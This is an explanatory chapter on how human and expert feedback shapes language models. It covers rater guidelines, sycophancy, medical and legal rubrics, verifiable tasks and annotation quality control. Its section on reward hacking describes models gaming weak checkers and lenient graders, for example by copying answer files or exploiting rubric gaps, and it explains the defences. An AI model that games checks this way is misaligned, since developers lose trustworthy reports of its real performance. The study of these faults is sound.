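Singhal and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04 in their standard experiments. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and a reward model may not learn such a slight preference. But the calculation shows how a model can do something nine times out of ten even though its raters were almost indifferent to it. A stronger drift penalty or less training would fix this, though either could also lose some of the improvements that raters did care about. More careful raters wouldn't fix it if they had the same slight preference.

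Guidelines alone can create a habit, whatever the raters' own taste, as OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's contractors may have done. The crowd workers who compared replies for HH-RLHF had to imagine that they had written the request themselves. A rater who follows that instruction may prefer the reply the user would have enjoyed.

Experiments on automatic judges isolate this effect better because no people score the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another model grade answers by them. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had mentioned sycophancy. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 sets of instructions and on 20 opposite sets. Unjustified agreement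 was about equally common under both at the start, but after 1,000 steps it was 39.9% with the original sets and 36.9% with the opposites.

The gap is modest, and the researchers had looked for values likely to cause the problem. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the wording of the instructions alone changed the model, and the gap kept growing as training went on.

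Instructions can also reduce a habit. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, Claude 2's reward model picked less sycophantic replies, even though its weights and the human choices it had learned from were the same. The reward model must have learned something about truthfulness that it didn't normally use. Rewriting an instruction also costs a developer much less than replacing a million comparisons.

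### Does it matter who the raters are?

The studies of offensive language found that different groups can make different judgments. It is harder to tell how much of that difference ends up in a model. OpenAI's test of InstructGPT's reward models on new contractors can't show how much, because those contractors came from the same vendors as the others.

The preference data in the sycophancy study can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the task. Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and had almost no general preference for agreement, which seems to suggest that a more international group of raters would resist flattery better. But they also saw different prompts and answers, and had four replies to choose from instead of two. In 70% of the resulting pairs, both replies agreed with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still recommend more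 representative groups of raters as one way to reduce sycophancy, which is sensible enough.

Word choice raises the same problem. Some commentators have suggested that models say "delve" because the word is more common in the English of countries where many raters live. According to Juzek and Ward, follow-up work hasn't supported this. Their own experiment can't test the idea because it had no comparison group from Europe or North America. They suggest two other explanations. One is that raters tend to be young, and most words like "delve" were already becoming more popular before language models arrived. The other is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, which people anywhere might do.

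A direct test would give different groups of raters the same pairs of answers and guidelines, train a copy of one model on each group's choices, and compare the copies. It would also need two copies trained on separate samples from a single group, to measure how much copies differ by chance. None of the experiments above did this.

A developer worried about a particular habit could first run a small experiment, giving one group of raters two versions of the guidelines and giving two groups the same version. If the raters' choices differ more between guidelines than between groups, hiring raters in other countries and giving them the same instructions will probably change little.

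## What do subject experts add through rubrics and tasks?

Better guidelines can change which habits raters pass on to a model, but they can't give raters specialist knowledge they lack. If two replies recommend different doses of a child's medicine, a crowd worker who doesn't know the right dose will probably choose by tone or length. Developers have therefore turned to physicians, lawyers, engineers and other experts for specialist subjects.

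Experts can also compare answers, but a comparison doesn't record the reasons for their choice. If a tax lawyer rejects an answer because it relies on a repealed rule, a rubric records that reason, and a model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers she never reads. Where a program can check the result, experts can instead write tasks with a known outcome. Much professional work can't be checked this way; for example, no program can determine whether a will is well drafted.

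### How experts write a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scale AI project that produced 1,100 requests about law and finance, with rubrics containing 19,356 criteria in total. Scale AI built them to test models, but the same steps would work for training data.

First, an expert writes a realistic request. The project's 182 professionals included lawyers with law degrees and finance experts with a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, and Scale AI discouraged exam-style questions. The company also encouraged them to hint at the country or state, because good advice about an eviction in Texas may be wrong in Ontario.

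Some projects then add an ideal answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the ideal answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A program that only looked for the number 780 could reward a harmful reply.

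Next, the expert writes the criteria (10 to 30 in PRBench). Each one covers a single point, has a true-or-false answer and contains everything a grader needs to judge it. For example, the expert would write "States that the tenant must get 60 days' notice" instead of "Gives the correct notice period", which doesn't tell the grader what the correct period is. For each criterion, the expert chooses a level of importance, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number of points between −10 and 10.

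*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds the rule that, in medicine, a criterion's wording must match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" a disease and "diagnostic of" it count as different claims. Of the 14 clinicians on that project, two set its scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes.

Finally, other people review the rubric. In PRBench, a second expert edited each rubric and sent feedback to its author, and an automatic check looked for broken rules. When independent experts later marked each criterion as valid or not, agreement was 93.9%. This suggests that the listed criteria are sound, but a reviewer can agree with all of them and still not notice that one is missing.

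### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a paediatrician writes this rubric for the parent's question about paracetamol:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to wait until at least four hours after the last dose | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to check the strength on the bottle | +3 | No | Yes |
| Names a specific sign that means she should call a doctor | +2 | Yes | No |
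| Recommends a cold bath to bring the fever down | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Total out of 10** | | **3** | **8** |

The score is the points a reply collects, divided by the most it could collect:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion k, and $c_k$ is 1 if the reply matches the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Reply A gets (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3 and reply B gets (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

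The size of a penalty matters. A reply that earns all ten points and also recommends the bath still scores 6, which may be fair for a cold bath. But if the fourth criterion were "Says that a double dose is safe" and carried the same penalty, the reply would still score twice as much as reply A does now. A penalty also counts for less in a long rubric. If the positive criteria add up to 80 points, even the maximum penalty of 10 removes only an eighth of a full score.

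During training, the model writes several replies to the same request. A second model, the grader, reads each reply with the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. Many developers then use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply's score with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four replies score 8, 3, 5 and 4, the average is 5. Training makes the first reply more likely, makes the second and fourth less likely, and barely changes the third. The group average replaces PPO's value function, so the developer has one fewer network to train.

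The paediatrician wrote the rubric once, but the grader can keep applying it to new replies as the model changes.

### What HealthBench shows about grading

Much of the research on medical rubrics uses HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that HealthBench's physicians developed 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic and 85% are in English, so HealthBench probably contains too few messages like those tired parents really type.

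OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709. This measure gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score well by marking everything as met.

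There is still plenty of room for error, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing context would help a little, but its absence explains only about 3% of the disagreement.

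Replies that are nearly good enough are also hard to grade. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the hardest verdicts to agree on often involved plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. "Call a doctor if you're worried" is a typical example. The paediatrician's third criterion settles such cases by requiring the reply to name a specific sign.

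When physicians do agree, the grader can be very accurate. In a later test described in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians agreed almost perfectly on 197 items, and GPT-4.1 matched their final verdicts 95.9% of the time.

A reply that scores well on a rubric isn't necessarily better than a doctor's. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' replies. But GPT-4.1 was also the grader, and a busy doctor's short reply loses points for every rubric item it omits. HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the test, notes that length can influence automatic grading.

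### Do rubrics train better models than simpler scores?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. In one experiment they used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
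| The same, but with an ideal answer for the grader to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without an ideal answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from an ideal answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat a plain score from 1 to 10. But rubrics that a model wrote from physicians' ideal answers did about as well as the physicians' own rubrics, so much of the experts' contribution may be the ideal answers. If so, a developer could save money by asking physicians only for answers and having a model turn them into criteria. The answers were far less useful as demonstrations, perhaps because a small model learned their style more easily than their medical judgment.

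Weighting the criteria carefully seemed to matter less. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. But a model had written those criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting a model's worst mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. In their larger experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

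HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has an advantage there. A multiple-choice science test gives fairer evidence. On that test, the best rubric method improved on the plain 1–10 score by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. All of these researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells expert data.

### Tasks that a program can check

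A verifiable reward is in effect a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. The developer needs only a question and its answer for a maths problem, but for office work or programming, people have to build a training environment in which the model can act and receive the results.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds dosing errors. A pharmacist and an engineer might build four things:

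1. The task: "List every child whose paracetamol dose was too high for their weight."
2. The starting state: a spreadsheet of 400 prescriptions, in which the pharmacist has planted seven realistic errors, including two where somebody entered a weight in pounds.
3. The tools: a spreadsheet program and a dosing guide.
4. The checker: a program that compares the model's list with the seven errors.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, got information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Environments for maths and coding came first, but demand is growing for ones that imitate office work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports just one.

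A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If all its attempts get the same score, GRPO has nothing to compare. When the model passes a task with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

With a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one pass is about 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. This is consistent with Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people said developers want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Almost every group of attempts still contains both passes and failures at that rate, so the reason is presumably that the model can learn more from a harder task.

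A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible. One way to check is to have another expert try to solve it without seeing the answer.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. A copy of a website also costs around $20,000, while one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging app, at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more in computing than it cost to buy.

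Programs that check answers also make mistakes. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, started with an existing program for marking maths answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their notation, such as "sqrt(13)" instead of the usual mathematical code, and accepted some wrong ones. Reflection fixed both problems and removed questions whose official answers the program couldn't interpret.

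Even an accurate checker may not test things an expert cares about, such as whether working code is easy to maintain. Rubrics can cover some of these things. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research that used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning in maths solutions with the right final answer. It also reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone.

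### How a model can pass and still fail

Models learn to exploit rubrics and checkers, a problem called reward hacking. In the dosing task, if the checker only counts the rows in the answer, the model can pass by listing any seven children. If the engineer leaves the list of planted errors in the same folder, the model can copy it.

Such weaknesses are common. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit sets of tasks in which a model types commands into a computer. Even in the cleanest set, only 35.8% of tasks passed. In another 40.4%, the checker could accept work that didn't solve the task, for example because it looked only at the format of the output. The audit probably passed some flawed tasks and failed some sound ones, but it would have to be very inaccurate for most of these tasks to be sound.

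A model trained with rubrics can exploit mistakes by the grader or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers.

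Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three other models rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or mentioned something related. For example, a reply that said "don't give too much" might get the points for the four-hour gap. PRBench's rule of one point per criterion should prevent some of the mistakes where a reply gets credit for meeting only part of a criterion.

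These findings weaken the HealthBench results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and testing. Some of the gain could come from exploiting that grader. But some of it is probably real, since HealthBench scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' study also rose under the weak grader before losing a quarter of the improvement.

A better grader can't fix a gap in the rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

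The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward replies for what they include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those rewarding inclusion carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding faults or being correct carried only 8.6%. A reply to the parent could earn points for naming 12 warning signs, even if three were wrong and the four-hour rule didn't appear until the ninth paragraph. HealthBench's physicians wrote more criteria about faults and correctness, but 76.1% of the weight there still rewards inclusion.

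The evidence is limited because models made all the judgments of overall quality and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. They also didn't test whether rebalancing the criteria would solve the problem. Still, listing what a good reply should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

### How authors repair rubrics and checkers

The most direct remedy is to read high-scoring replies and change the rubric. After seeing the reply with 12 warning signs, the paediatrician could take off 5 points for any false medical claim and 3 for putting the main advice after the first paragraph. If one criterion covered both the gap between doses and the daily maximum, she could split it in two. Experts are most useful when they can see what the current model does, because they can't anticipate every way a poor reply could score well when they first write the rubric.

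Researchers are trying to automate parts of this. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. It also uses a stronger grader from a different company to rescore replies every 20 steps, because a widening gap between the two graders' scores is a sign of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a grader known biases and watches for when a model starts to exploit them.

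Checkers are easier to test because a developer can run them on work that should pass and work that should fail. For Beam's command-line tasks, Reflection required a reference solution to pass all five runs and a script that did nothing to fail all five. It then had a model try to pass each task with wrong or incomplete work, and removed every task where the model succeeded. It also moved the checker to a separate environment so the model couldn't tamper with it.

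For software tasks, Reflection also looked for checkers that were too strict by having a model try to write a reasonable solution that fitted the instructions but failed the hidden tests. The pharmacist's checker would have the same fault if it accepted only a list in alphabetical order, because a model could find all seven errors and get no reward.

Much of this checking is now automatic, and models build many of the tasks. Reflection still used expert annotators to find cases where the automatic checks gave the wrong verdict or failed to serve their purpose. It then updated the checks and worked with its vendors to improve the tasks they supplied. Some faults became obvious only when a model tried the tasks. In one batch, the model was supposed to work out what a program did by using it, but could instead take the program apart and read how it worked.

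## How is human work checked before it is used?

People's labels and ratings are harder to test than a checking program, which a developer can run on work that should fail. For most items that people label or rate, nobody has recorded the right answer, so developers and vendors use a series of partial checks.

### The checks in order

| Check | What happens | Fault it finds | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
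| Screening | Applicants do sample tasks | Weak skills or poor language | Carelessness that starts after hiring |
| Training | Workers study the guidelines and practise | Misread rules | Mistakes in the guidelines |
| Calibration round | Everyone labels the same items and compares answers with an expert's | Different readings of a rule | Cases that the round didn't include |
| Gold items | The vendor mixes tasks with known answers into ordinary work | Guessing | Poor judgment on tasks with no single right answer |
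| Repeated labelling | Several people label an item separately | One person's slips | Mistakes they all make |
| Senior review | An experienced worker reads a sample | Odd habits, tiredness | Anything outside the sample |
| Settlement | A vote, a discussion or an expert decides the final label | Conflicting labels | Items on which everyone was wrong |
| Batch audit | The developer inspects the delivered data | Duplicates, blank answers, software faults | Plausible answers that are wrong |

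Kocoń and colleagues used most of these checks when they collected preference ratings for their Polish models. Seventy people applied to be external annotators and took a test in which they rated answers, corrected bad ones and justified low scores. All annotators then judged 100 items that experts had already labelled, and they received individual reports on their mistakes. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to real work.

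Senior annotators spot-checked each batch for extreme scores, inconsistent ratings of similar prompts and too many skipped items. Annotators could skip at most 5% of rating tasks but up to 40% of ranking tasks, so the rankings may underrepresent difficult prompts. Finally, scripts checked for faults such as blank answers, duplicates, and pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers were identical, but such scripts cannot detect when an annotator chose the worse answer.

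Gold items work well for finding people who guess. Suppose a vendor gives a new worker ten gold items with two possible answers each and requires eight right. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing. But a worker who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time still has a 7% chance of failing. Gold items also tend to be easy, because experts had to agree on the answers, so a worker can get them all right and still misjudge close cases.

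Developers can check preference ratings by asking annotators for written reasons. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information or left out something relevant. A language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers reviewed annotators with many flags and removed all the work of those whose annotations were poor. After submitting each judgment, annotators saw a model's list of the details in the message and could revise their answer. They didn't see the list earlier, so it couldn't influence their first answer.

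Written reasons for a choice are weaker evidence than they seem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI replies and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were about as long as explanations of real choices. One participant, who had chosen a sensible reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the swapped reply as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

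The experiment doesn't prove that people's original choices were careless, because they may trust a website that tells them what they picked. But a developer whose software recorded choices the wrong way round couldn't count on the annotators to notice. Wu mentions a real software fault, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

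### How much agreement is enough?

When several people label the same items, a developer can measure inter-annotator agreement, or how often they give an item the same label. The raw percentage can mislead if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two people would reach by chance if each gave out labels at random but kept their usual proportions. Suppose two people label 100 messages:

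| | Second person: safe | Second person: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: safe** | 70 | 10 |
| **First person: unsafe** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 messages, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each says "safe" 80% of the time, so by chance both would say "safe" on 64% of messages and "unsafe" on 4%, which makes $p_e$ 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If they had agreed on 40 safe and 40 unsafe messages instead, agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.6. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%.

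In a more extreme case, from the privacy study, annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a message left something out, but kappa was only 0.120. They agreed slightly more often, 78.4% of the time, on whether a message leaked something, with a kappa of 0.558. Tamber and colleagues attribute the lower kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in 16.5% of messages.

Rarity does lower kappa, but the low value also reflects a real problem. Those figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked it only about 27% of the time. The researchers say the likely reason is that annotators didn't see the emails and other records the agent had worked from, so they mostly noticed a missing detail only if the other message contained it. Showing annotators the records might fix that, but more training wouldn't.

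### How do several labels become one?

The usual method is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers cases where all three annotators are right, and the second covers cases where exactly two are. With p = 0.8, the total is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. With five such annotators, it would be 94.2%.

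In practice, people often make the same mistakes. Suppose the guidelines never mention children who are hard to wake, or a message contains slang that none of the annotators know. Imagine that 15% of items fool everyone, and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall:

| | Independent mistakes | 15% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 80% |
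| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 91% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 84% |

In the second case, the majority label can't be more than 85% accurate, however many annotators the vendor adds. Annotators also agree much more often in that case, so a developer who chose a vendor by its agreement rate would pick the worse data.

A majority vote also treats a careful annotator and a careless one alike. Dawid and Skene dealt with this in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which used anaesthetists' assessments of patients as its example. Their method estimates the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together, without gold items:

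1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often they use each label for each kind of item.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, using those estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that item i truly belongs in category k is

$$P(T_i=k)\propto q_k\prod_a \pi^{(a)}_{k,\,\ell_{ia}}$$

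where $q_k$ is how common the category is, $\ell_{ia}$ is the label that annotator a gave the item, and $\pi^{(a)}_{k,\ell}$ is how often that annotator says ℓ when the truth is k. An annotator who marks everything "unsafe" has no effect on the result, because "unsafe" from that person is equally likely whatever the truth.

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first says "unsafe" and the others say "safe". If the two labels are equally common, the odds in favour of "unsafe" are 19 × (2/3)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the method chooses "unsafe". A majority vote among these three people would be right only 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the first annotator alone.

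The method needs annotators to label some of the same items, and its basic form assumes that they make mistakes independently. If two of three annotators share a misunderstanding, the method may rate the third as inaccurate.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a related idea for people who choose between two replies in a chatbot. A company can't slip gold items into users' own conversations or make them answer twice. Cai and Li instead have the two replies come from two different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, prefers it with probability

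$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model's replies 70% of the time (μ = 70%). A user who picks them 52% of the time then has an estimated attentiveness of 0.1, and the company can discard their choices. But someone who carefully prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look just as inattentive. The simple version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone, though the researchers suggest grouping users to relax this assumption.

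### How common are errors, and how often do people report checks?

The best-known estimate of errors in ordinary labels comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). A program flagged suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets, and crowd workers checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet's own team had found only 0.3%, but the two teams probably counted different things as errors.

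Error rates for preferences are much higher and less certain. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites research that found that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates error rates of 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which is based on Reddit votes.

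The 2024 paper lists a reward model that disagrees with SHP's labels only 26.3% of the time, so the last estimate can't mean that 48% of those labels are random mistakes. If it did, even a perfect judge would disagree with 48% of them. The votes must therefore follow some pattern, even if it differs from the standard used for the estimate. An "error rate" for preferences partly measures the difference between two standards of what a good answer is.

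Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how often researchers describe their checks. A language model extracted the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2025:

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90% |
| Annotators' expertise | 87% |
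| An agreement statistic | About 40% |
| Guidelines that others could use to repeat the work | 34% |
| Filtering of annotations after collection | 25% |
| A method for settling disagreements | 24% |
| Training for annotators | 19% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since a task with one annotator has no agreement to report. The researchers stress that a paper may not mention every check its authors carried out. The share of tasks that reported training annotators rose from 13% before 2022 to 21% afterwards, and the share with released guidelines doubled from 20% to 40%, but filtering became slightly less common. Only five tasks used votes weighted by annotators' reliability or expertise, so methods like Dawid and Skene's are rare in this literature, although they're nearly fifty years old.

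The figures are approximate, because even two human readers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether a paper reported filtering. The figures cover published research, and commercial developers disclose less about their data.

### What do rating errors do to a trained model?

To measure the damage in their 2024 noise experiments, Gao, Alon and Metzler needed a right answer for every comparison. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, as the researchers who studied over-optimisation did. They made a chosen share of its preferences wrong, used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the result, and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

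When fewer than 30% of preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of preferences were wrong, but it did harm at 50%, where the preferences contained no information. This may explain how developers got useful models from raters who often disagreed.

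The researchers then removed pairs in which the two answers had similar scores. This improved the model when errors were concentrated on such close pairs, even though it discarded over half of the data, but it didn't help when errors were spread evenly. The filter used the same reward model that determined which answer was actually better. No developer has such a model, so a real filter would probably do worse. A stronger drift penalty generally didn't help.

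A developer may not notice that its ratings are getting worse. Wu trained two small reward models on the HH-RLHF preference dataset after reversing random labels. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved when about 16% were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

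The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. If 90% of raters prefer an answer and 20% of the labels are then reversed, 74% of the labels will favour it. The score difference that best fits the data falls from about 2.2 to 1.0, but the same answer still wins. Narrowing the gap does less damage than reversing the order, because a developer can partly compensate with a weaker drift penalty. With limited data, though, other influences can more easily obscure a narrow gap. Wu found that scores depended more on length as the share of reversed labels grew.

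Wu also reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, which nearly destroyed the useful signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. The 2024 experiments had found little difference between kinds of error at the same overall rate. The results probably differ because the simulated raters in those experiments chose inconsistently on close pairs, so their errors partly averaged out, while Wu's reversed labels were consistently wrong. A shared bias on close pairs is therefore probably more harmful than the same amount of random error.

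*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results that look more reassuring. A reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test with 25% of its labels corrupted, close to its score with clean labels, and 0.757 with 50% corrupted. But the corrupted labels were arbitrary, not reversed as in Wu's experiment. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time, so corrupting 50% of the labels made only about a quarter of them wrong. In Wu's experiment, the same level of corruption made the labels useless.

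Labelling errors seem to do more harm when a program rewards a model by checking its answers against a key than when the model learns from human comparisons. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Models got measurably worse when 20% to 30% of the data was wrong, and on a hard maths exam even 10% made their reasoning shorter. At 50%, several algorithms designed to cope with errors still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. Similar comparisons can offset one that was labelled the wrong way round, but a wrong answer key penalises every correct solution to its problem. It is therefore probably worth paying a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer.

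### Workers who paste in model output

A developer that pays for human writing may get a model's writing instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots do this kind of task well.

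To check whether workers had used a chatbot, researchers in one study trained a detector on summaries by people and by ChatGPT. They also recorded keystrokes, which show whether someone typed the text or pasted it. Neither method is enough alone. A detector can wrongly flag a worker who writes in a formal style, and keystroke records can mislead because a worker may paste text from their own notes or retype a chatbot's answer.

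In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used models when the instructions didn't mention them. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. The summaries written with models were good but more alike. When the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer important keywords. A vendor that grades work on quality alone therefore gives its workers a reason to use a chatbot.

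Some standard checks now offer little protection. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood describes a program that answered surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Requiring detailed explanations may not help either, because chatbots produce them easily.

Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference ratings, because a worker who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then clicks on it leaves no text to examine. Very fast or unusually regular answers might be a sign of it. If three annotators all consult the same chatbot, they will also share its mistakes, so their agreement will be high but their majority vote will be little better than one chatbot's opinion.

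### Is disagreement an error?

Most of these methods assume that each item has one right label and treat any other label as a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes label noise from ambiguity, where there may be no single correct preference. For example, one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long.

Removing disagreement between annotators makes most sense when a developer wants consistent behaviour. A filter has to block a message or let it through, and users should get the same treatment regardless of which annotator labelled similar messages. Much disagreement also comes from tiredness, misread guidelines or careless clicks. The noise experiments show that such errors make models worse, so there is no benefit in preserving them for the sake of diverse opinions.

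Annotators often disagree for reasons that a majority vote would hide. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples and attributed them to systematic factors rather than chance. Majority votes can also erase a smaller group's view, a problem that the DICES dataset of safety ratings was designed to reveal. For some subjects, human judgment is the only standard. Tamber and colleagues argue that it helps define what a privacy violation is, so developers have no independent correct answer to check annotators against.

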